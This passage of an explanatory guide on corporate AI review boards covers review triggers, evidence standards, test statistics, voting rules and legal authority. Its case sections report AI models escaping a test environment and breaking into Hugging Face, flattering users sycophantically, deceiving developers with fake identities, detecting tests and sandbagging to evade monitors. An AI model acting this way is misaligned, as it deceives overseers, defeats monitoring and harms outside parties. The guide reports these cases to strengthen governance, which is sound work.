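| Wide | 114 | 1 | 17% | 5.7 |
| None, review everything | 400 | 0 | 5% | 20 |

The wide screen needs three more reviewers and catches three more serious systems a year. That would be worth the money if a serious failure costs more than a reviewer's annual salary, as a discrimination lawsuit easily could. Reviewing everything would catch the last serious system but take another 14 reviewers.

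A company that widens its trigger for review without hiring more reviewers may identify fewer serious systems. Three reviewers with 600 days between them would have about five days for each of the 114 cases. Suppose reviewers recognise the danger in 90% of the serious systems they examine when they have ten days for each review. With the narrow trigger, they would identify about 14 of the company's 20 serious systems. To match that with the wide trigger, they would have to recognise the danger in 76% of the serious systems they examine, in roughly half the time per review.

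Real caseloads can be much larger. Microsoft recorded more than 450 sensitive uses in its latest reporting year, or almost nine a week. At ten days each, they would occupy more than 22 full-time reviewers, so a company with that many cases would need either a large staff or much shorter reviews for most of them.

Companies also don't know what share of serious cases their triggers catch, because nobody has examined the systems that skipped review. They can audit a random sample of those systems, but serious misses are rare. The narrow screen clears 346 launches, 4 of them serious, and a random audit of 50 would have a 53% chance of missing all 4. Auditors would learn more by adding cases that fell just short of triggering review.

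### The objection from weekly releases

A committee that meets once a month cannot approve every change to a product that developers update weekly. If it tries, developers will wait for approval of trivial changes or learn to describe them as maintenance. OpenAI says it relies more on automated tests partly because its releases now come faster. It uses slower investigations by experts where the tests leave doubt.

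Tiered review solves part of the problem. The company in the example could use the wide screen and give each of its 114 flagged launches a one-day second look. If that cleared two thirds of the false alarms and no serious systems, 51 cases would remain for full review. The two stages would take 624 working days in total, or about three reviewers. That is nearly the same staffing as the narrow screen, with only one serious system missed. But it is optimistic to assume that a one-day look would never clear a serious system, and each one cleared by mistake would add another miss.

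The review board can also delegate approval. A trained reviewer could decide routine cases within limits the board sets, while the board receives a list of the decisions and can review any of them itself. The reviewer should not report to the manager who promised the release date, because that would put the decision back under the manager's influence, as it was before the company had a charter.

A board can also approve a class of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications, how it will test them and their possible effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for smaller models derived from one below the High threshold, unless it has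 reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

Small changes can add up, though. Suppose the board allows updates that widen the gap in accuracy between older and younger applicants by less than one percentage point. Fifty weekly updates of 0.2 points each would all pass but together widen the gap by ten points. Developers should measure each change against the last version that received a full review, not against last week's release.

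Meta has gone much further towards automation. NPR's Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, reviewers had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, but not by default.

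Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. But internal documents NPR had seen suggested that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product teams, which Meta judges on how fast they launch, would treat the questionnaire as a formality.

Automating most decisions could be reasonable if most launches are harmless, as they are in the example. But if people reviewed only 10% of those 400 launches, they would review 40, and even the narrow screen flags 54. The company would need a more accurate screen or would have to release some flagged systems without human review. Meta's 90% figure alone doesn't show whether its process is safe, because that also depends on how many serious risks the automated part misses.

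### Systems that never leave the company

A review requirement triggered by release does not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. OpenAI has published two frameworks that treat such models differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially extend the frontier of capability. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence.) The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, applies to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internally deployed ones, "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms".

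| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Significant new agents, and Critical models during development | Some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, chemical to nuclear, manipulation, loss of control |
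| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with Californian and EU law |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. That is fair on internal use, but less fair on the scale of harm, where the newer framework covers much smaller harms, or on manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 2026 announcement maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework's weaker coverage of internal use still matters, because it has more legal force: a breach can bring penalties under Californian law.

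An incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why internal use needs its own trigger for review. Models the company was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

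In this case the harm came from the kind of test that would normally supply the evidence for a review. Nobody had yet proposed to release the models, so a rule requiring review before release would have come too late. It is also unclear whether a test counts as internal deployment. OpenAI's framework allows a review at a checkpoint during development, but only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk.

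OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the earlier stages. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the findings about Astra had made its containment work more urgent at every stage of training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. California sued the company that month, alleging that its AI development lacked adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

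### A specimen scope clause

The following clause is for a company that builds both general-purpose models and products based on them. A smaller company that only buys models could omit the capability condition and the rule on hazardous tests. The time limits are only examples.

> Developers must not release a system until they have the approval its tier requires. "Release" means any use outside the development team, including a pilot, a field trial, a partner's test or use by the company's own staff. Review is compulsory if any of these conditions applies: (a) foreseeable use or misuse could seriously injure someone, restrict their rights, or affect their access to work, education, credit, housing, healthcare or public services; (b) the system's use is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, even if the legal duties do not yet apply or the developers believe that an exemption does; (c) tests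 show that a model has reached a capability threshold in Schedule A, or cannot rule it out; or (d) the model, its data, users, market, tools or safeguards have changed enough since the last full review that its findings may no longer hold. If a model may reach a Schedule A threshold, developers must obtain approval of a containment and monitoring plan before they give it tools or network access, even for a test. Developers must enter every proposed release in the register and answer the scope questions. The review board's staff then assign a tier within two working days, choosing the higher one if in doubt. Developers may release a Tier 1 system, which meets none of the conditions, once staff have confirmed its tier. A delegated reviewer from outside the product's management line decides Tier 2 cases. The board decides Tier 3 cases, which include every system under (c) and any other system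 that could cause severe or widespread harm. The board may approve a described class of routine changes for up to six months, but developers must test each change against the last version that received a full review. Only the board's chair may exempt a system from review, and an exemption takes effect only when the chair enters it in the register with written reasons. Every quarter, staff must examine a random sample of Tier 1 releases, together with those that came closest to meeting a condition, and report any misclassified systems to the board.

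## The evidence developers submit and the standard for approval

Once staff have assigned a system to a tier, its developers assemble the evidence file. The charter should list what the file must contain, so that developers cannot leave out unwelcome results such as the hiring software's accuracy by age. The board should not start a review until the file is complete.

| Part of the file | What the developers of the hiring software would supply |
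|---|---|
| Purpose and affected people | The jobs, countries and languages the software is for, who sees its rankings, and which applicants it ranks |
| Impact assessment | How a wrong ranking could hurt each group of applicants, how badly, and how many people |
| Test results | Accuracy and rejection rates for each group, with sample sizes and every test run |
| Outside testing | A report by testers whom the developers do not manage, with the access they had |
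| Known failures | Errors and complaints from trials, including those the developers think they have fixed |
| Planned safeguards | Recruiters' checks, appeals and monitoring, with evidence that each one works |

The impact assessment should come before the tests, because it tells developers what to measure. If nobody has written down that older applicants might fare badly, nobody is likely to test for it. Of everything they submit, developers will be most tempted to shorten the list of known failures. An empty list more often means they did not look hard than that the system has no faults.

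OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the evidence into two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the Safety Advisory Group the results of automated tests, and the group can ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. If a model crosses a capability threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

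Outsiders rarely see a complete file, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of one. It includes findings that count against release, such as evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the card on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people have authorised, and on 22 September it corrected health results that a misconfigured test had distorted. A review board should keep the version it approved and require developers to report corrections, since a corrected figure could undermine the approval.

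### Safety cases

Even with a complete set of test results, someone still has to argue from the results to the conclusion that the system is safe. A safety case is that argument, with evidence for each step, made for a stated use and setting. Britain required offshore oil operators to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The nuclear and defence industries also use them.

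For the hiring software, the main claim might be that it will not reject qualified applicants over 50 noticeably more often than younger ones when American recruiters use it to fill office jobs. The developers could support it with four smaller claims:

- The test applicants resemble real ones. The evidence is a comparison with last year's applications.
- Among equally qualified test applicants, the gap in rejection rates is below two percentage points. The evidence is the test results.
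- Recruiters notice and reverse most wrongful rejections. The evidence is a trial with planted errors.
- Customers cannot retrain the software without a new review. The evidence is a technical lock and the terms of the contract.

The review board can now look for the weakest step. If recruiters in the trial reversed only one in three planted errors, the third claim fails. The developers must then improve the check or show that the main claim holds without it. Because the case covers only office jobs in the United States, it does not support a launch in Brazil.

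OpenAI lists claims that could support the release of a dangerous model. Developers can argue that malicious users cannot get harmful help from it, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. They must also consider the risk that the model causes harm on its own initiative, and might argue that it cannot carry out long tasks alone or lacks access to the tools it would need. Each claim calls for different evidence. For monitoring, OpenAI suggests measuring how often the monitors catch testers trying to evade them.

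A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those who compiled it had assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Developers who have spent a year on a product can easily make a similar assumption. A charter can counter this by requiring someone outside the team to write the case against release and the developers to answer it in the file.

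### Burden of proof

Reviewers will often finish a file unsure whether the system is safe enough to release. That doubt stops the release if the developers have to show that the system is safe enough, but the release goes ahead if the board has to show that it is dangerous.

For high tiers, developers should have to show that the remaining risk is no higher than a stated level. They hold the data and run the tests, so they can produce evidence far more easily than the board can, and a board that had to prove danger would depend on them for the proof. The stated level should be above zero because nobody can prove a system will never cause harm, and a board that demanded such proof would block everything. Blocking can also hurt people, such as patients who would have benefited from a diagnostic tool. For low tiers, it is reasonable to let a release proceed unless staff find a specific reason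 to stop it.

OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the developers once a model reaches its High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it is unsure, it can request more evaluation, and if it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently". It also wants the group's demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

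A model below the High threshold needs no such finding, so OpenAI's classification of a model determines whether one is required. The company tends to classify cautiously. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, the central question is whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic answers it in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling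 Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

Anthropic previously committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It has dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not significantly increase the chance of a catastrophe, but it will not promise to meet that standard alone. It does promise that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay a highly capable model until it has such an argument.

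This makes the standard depend partly on the market. Any product team could reason the same way, for instance by arguing that applicants will face a competitor's biased software anyway. OpenAI also allows such comparisons. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires both its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

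Risk Reports do not follow the release calendar, so they cannot replace a file for each launch. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report.

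The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets companies show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it includes a risk-acceptance step. A company that signs up sets measurable risk tiers or other criteria, compares the model with them and adds a safety margin for the limits of its assessment. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. In its compliance framework, OpenAI promises to document why it accepts the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. A review board could use those conditions as triggers for re-review.

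| | What the company must conclude | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | More evaluation |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The benefits justify the identified risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use their judgement |
| EU Code of Practice | The risks are acceptable under the company's own criteria, with a safety margin | The company may not proceed until it finds the risks acceptable |

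The Code is the strictest of the three about doubt, but the company still writes the criteria and applies them to itself.

### How many clean tests are enough

Where developers can count failures, simple arithmetic shows how much testing a claim needs. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

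*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 clean trials. If one of *n* trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Developers might generate 30,000 test applications by rewording 300 originals a hundred times each. Software that handles an original well will probably handle its rewordings too, so the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials, in which case the bound would be close to 1%.

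The 30,000-trial requirement also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If an automatic grader misses one failure in five, the developers need 37,500 clean trials instead. The developers must also report every run, because repeated attempts make a clean result more likely. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, but a team that makes five such runs and submits only the best has a 23% chance.

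An average failure rate is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in one test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. That is a large improvement on Sol, which resisted 96.23%. But if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts against Astra would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, unless another safeguard stopped the attack.

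### How much risk justifies a block

Another formula deals with the decision itself. Let *q* be the probability that releasing the system would cause serious harm, *L* the cost of wrongly releasing it and *D* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Releasing has an expected cost of *qL*. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*, because it is a mistake only if the system would have been harmless. The board should block when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, which means when:

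*q* > *D*/(*D* + *L*)

If wrongly blocking the hiring software would cost $2 million and wrongly releasing it would cost $100 million, *L* is 50 times *D* and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A board that had to show that harm was more likely than not would be acting as if the two mistakes cost the same.

The threshold depends heavily on whose costs count. If the company expects to pay only $5 million of that $100 million and rejected applicants bear the rest, its own threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%. The charter should specify that *L* includes harm to people outside the company.

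The formula also allows only two choices, release or block, but the board can often hold the release for another test. If the chance of serious harm is 3%, the expected cost is $3 million for releasing now and $1.94 million for blocking. A further test that costs $300,000, catches 80% of dangerous systems and raises no false alarms would reduce the expected total cost to $900,000. If the software passed, the chance of harm would fall to about 0.6%, and the board could approve it.

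Reviewers can confuse *p*, the failure rate per use, with *q*, the chance that a release causes serious harm. Even if the software passes 30,000 clean trials, its failure rate could be close to 1 in 10,000. If a single failure counts as serious harm, that rate would mean a 63% chance of serious harm in the first 10,000 uses. To show that this chance is below 2%, the developers would have to demonstrate a failure rate of about 1 in 500,000, which takes roughly 1.5 million clean trials. Few teams can run that many realistic tests, so most also need safeguards that limit the damage when the system fails.

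Both *q* and *L* are often guesses. For a possible catastrophe, *L* is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and the answer depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. In such cases, a board is better off with a fixed rule, such as no release without specified safeguards. The formula is most useful for ordinary products, where developers and reviewers have to state their estimates to apply it and can then see where they disagree.

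### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after giving good usage figures more weight than its own testers' doubts. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

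OpenAI's update had done well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in a small trial against the old version. Some of the expert testers who try out each model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they mainly described a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have supported their concern. It gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

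OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial had the same weakness because it also measured what users liked, and adding more users would only have made that measurement more precise.

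OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking the launch, even if it could not measure them well and the usage figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had updated ten days before the release, did not cover the problem because its thresholds concern only capabilities that could cause severe harm.

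### Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI had to decide whether to keep developing its Astra model without yet knowing how dangerous it was. In August, it warned that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

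OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused on 18 August. This was less than the halt that the *Preparedness Framework* required for a Critical model. OpenAI says it treats a model as Critical when it cannot rule out Critical capability. It could argue that such a model has not necessarily reached the threshold, but that would fit poorly with this practice. A charter should specify which work stops while a classification is uncertain.

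OpenAI described its new evidence when it confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

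In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The requests it did not refuse would still have to get past other safeguards. Another test gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests simulating the original benchmark, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 runs without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 1,000 with up to 0.3%.

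OpenAI released Astra two days later, initially limiting its advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The company had said the safeguards were meant to stop malicious users from carrying out such attacks and to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model, but it gave no pass mark for either aim. It described these aims in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the standard before it saw the results.

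OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that, in alignment tests, the model was more prone to deception and more likely to exceed its instructions than earlier models.

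The Associated Press called this a delay, while Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI intended to build later versions from the same base model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

The decision fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, under which deception can block a launch, although Jain does not mention that rule in the quoted remarks. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the chief executive made the final decision or delegated it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or what score would have been good enough. OpenAI publishes system cards when it releases models, so outsiders can learn more about the evidence for a model it approves than for one it holds back.

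Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected that a private company with strong financial reasons to release was making it. Security specialists had already disagreed about the August pause. In Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026), John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called for "meaningful oversight and accountability" from outside. Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology argued that openly available models had similar capabilities, so restrictions mainly hurt legitimate customers. If Mo is right, holding Astra back prevented less harm than it seemed to, but OpenAI's own rule would require rigorous confirmation before it relaxed any safeguards for that reason.

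### Why a clean test now proves less

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In simulations Jackson describes, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, for example. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model four weeks earlier.

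Both findings may be accurate, since the tests differed. Astra often appeared to detect the institute's simulation, so it might have acted differently elsewhere, although it attacked even targets it described as real. The institute published its results more than three weeks after the release. Reviewers who had seen only OpenAI's alignment tests would have had a much more favourable picture, which is a strong reason to require outside testing before approval.

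Models can also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

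The 3/*n* rule assumes that a clean trial is a fair sample of future behaviour, and developers can no longer take that for granted with the most capable models. They should therefore bear the burden of proving that the model did not recognise that it was being tested, or else assume in the safety case that it might behave worse after release.

### A specimen evidence clause

The following clause uses the tiers from the specimen scope clause. Schedule B would set out the acceptance standard for each kind of harm, as a number where developers can measure the risk and as a list of required safeguards where they cannot.

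> Developers must submit a complete evidence file at least 15 working days before the proposed release of a Tier 3 system, and at least five before the proposed release of a Tier 2 system. The file must contain (a) the system's intended use and setting, and the people it could affect; (b) an impact assessment completed before the developers chose their tests; (c) the results of every test run, including repeated and abandoned runs, with sample sizes and separate results for each affected group; (d) all known failures and any tester's unresolved doubts, in the tester's own words; and (e) each planned safeguard, with evidence that it works. For a Tier 3 system, the file must also contain a report by testers who do not answer to the developers and who chose their own tests, a safety case for the stated use, and a case against release written by someone outside the team, with the developers'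 reply. Developers must show that the remaining risk meets the standard in Schedule B, which the review board must set before it sees the results. Estimates of harm must include harm to people outside the company. A competitor's conduct is not evidence that a system is safe. A tester's reasoned concern counts as evidence even if no measurement supports it, and developers cannot rebut it with favourable usage figures alone. If a model may recognise tests or conceal its abilities, developers must explain how this affects each result they rely on. If the evidence is inconclusive, the board must withhold approval and state within five working days what further evidence it needs or what narrower release it would accept. Developers must report any correction to the file within two working days, even after approval. The company must keep every version of every file, including those for systems it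 did not release.

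## What makes a review board's decision binding

A review board can withhold approval from a system it doubts, but the charter determines whether that stops the release. If the board objects on Monday to hiring software that a product manager has promised to a customer for Friday, the manager can still release it unless the charter gives the board authority to block it.

| Power | Effect of the objection | How the release can still go ahead |
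|---|---|---|
| Advisory authority | The manager learns the board's view | The manager releases on Friday |
| Comply-or-explain | The company must follow the board's opinion or give written reasons | The manager writes the reasons and releases on Friday |
| Hold | The release waits for a fixed period, such as ten working days | The period runs out |
| Veto with override | The release waits until the board changes its decision | A named higher authority overrules the board |
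| Veto without override | The release waits until the board changes its decision | The company changes the charter |

If the board has only advisory authority, its members have until Friday to persuade the manager. If it can impose a hold, the manager misses the promised date and so has a reason to negotiate, and senior executives have time to look at the dispute. If it has a veto, the developers must persuade the board.

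Comply-or-explain works only if someone reads the explanations. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to comply with a corporate governance code or explain in their annual reports why they have not. Investors who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors. Inside a company there may be no such reader, and a manager could satisfy the rule by writing "commercial reasons". The charter should therefore name a reader, such as the board of directors, and require an answer to each of the review board's objections.

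Even a veto that no one can override is limited if the company can quickly rewrite the charter to remove it. A review board's power therefore depends partly on the procedure for amending the charter.

A company can also give its board different powers for different risk tiers, such as comply-or-explain for routine products and a veto with override for systems that could cause severe harm.

### How voting rules can undo a veto

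A review board can hold a veto and still be unable to use it. Suppose five of its seven members think a piece of hiring software is unsafe, and each member has an 80% chance of attending the meeting. If the board needs four votes to block a release, there is a 26% chance that too few of the five will attend and the software will be released even though most members oppose it. If it needs five votes, the chance rises to 67%.

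The charter can avoid this by requiring four votes to approve a release instead of four votes to block one. Only two members support the software, so it would not be approved, no matter how many members were absent. This rule also makes it harder to approve a safe system, but the developers can ask for another meeting and have a strong incentive to do so.

A quorum, the number of members who must attend for a vote to count, creates a similar problem. With the same attendance and a quorum of five, about 15% of meetings would be unable to decide anything. The outcome then depends on the rule for missed deadlines. If silence counts as approval, a manager who expects to lose can hope for a poorly attended meeting or submit the file just before a holiday. Members can block a system indefinitely without giving reasons if silence counts as refusal.

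The US Food and Drug Administration lets companies proceed without a decision at one stage and makes them wait for one at another. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the agency orders a hold. It cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date. A review board could copy this by letting low-tier releases proceed after a deadline unless it objects, and holding high-tier ones until it approves them. To stop members from using delay as a veto, the charter could require overdue high-tier cases to go to a committee of directors.

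Conditional approval can weaken a decision in a less obvious way. The review board might approve hiring software on the condition that recruiters learn to catch most wrongful rejections. If the manager may release the software first and train the recruiters later, only the manager's goodwill ensures that the training happens once the customer has the product. The charter should require developers to meet each condition before release unless the board sets a later deadline. It should also require the board's staff to confirm that each condition has been met, and end the approval if the developers miss the deadline.

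### Whose authority an internal committee uses

An internal committee's decisions, which companies often describe as binding, bind only the people ranked below whoever created the committee. If a head of product sets up a review committee, it can reject a product team's proposal, but the head of product can overrule the decision or abolish the committee. If the chief executive sets it up, only the chief executive or the board of directors can overrule it or abolish it. The committee's authority is delegated, and its members, as employees, normally have no legal means of keeping it.

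OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or a designated alternate also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair.

The group therefore has only advisory authority. OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model. It does not promise to disclose when leadership rejects the group's advice, as a comply-or-explain rule would require.

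A company can make an internal committee's authority more secure by having its board of directors adopt the committee's charter by resolution. Managers then cannot change the charter on their own, though the directors still can.

### The legal limits on giving power away

Directors also face limits on how much of their power they can hand over. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law provides that a company's affairs shall be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", except as the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. If directors promised an outside ethics body a permanent veto over the main product without such an exception, a shareholder could argue in court that they had given up a duty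 the law assigns to them.

Companies have several ways round this, and they can combine them.

The simplest way to make a review board's decisions binding is to set it up as a committee of directors. Section 141(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a board of directors give a committee of one or more of its members nearly all of its powers. The exceptions include changing the bylaws and approving matters that need a shareholder vote. The committee can be given the power to block a product release, and managers are then legally bound by its decision. However, its members must be directors of the company, and the full board of directors can usually withdraw the powers it has delegated.

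A contract can also make a review board's decisions binding. In 2024, a Delaware court struck down much of an agreement that let an investment bank's founder approve many of its directors' decisions in advance. The state's legislature then added section 122(18) to its corporation law, which lets a company agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body. A review board could be that body, but the contract must be with such a shareholder. A contract with an independent panel of ethicists who own no shares would not fall under the section and would be easier to challenge.

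A company can use its certificate of incorporation to create a special class of shares whose holder elects some of the directors or must approve certain changes. These rights are hard to reverse because the company generally cannot remove them without the consent of that class. They usually concern who governs the company, and much less often what it releases.

Finally, a company can make a public agreement with a regulator. If it breaks the agreement, a public authority may sue, a threat that a review board of employees could never make. Companies seldom make such agreements unless the regulator can withhold something they want.

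### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI used all four when it restructured in October 2025. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The nonprofit that controlled the business needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) set out the committee's position.

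Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same standard applies to the committee's own decisions. OpenAI put this standard in the company's certificate of incorporation, where section 141(a) allows exceptions to the usual rule.

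This removes shareholder profit as an argument for an early release, but a director could still favour one for the sake of the mission. The director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, or that revenue from the next model will pay for safety research.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so it cannot use the company's authority as a committee of the company's own directors could. In paragraph 9, OpenAI therefore promises a contract between the two organisations that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it a strong remedy if the company breaks the contract.

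Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer.

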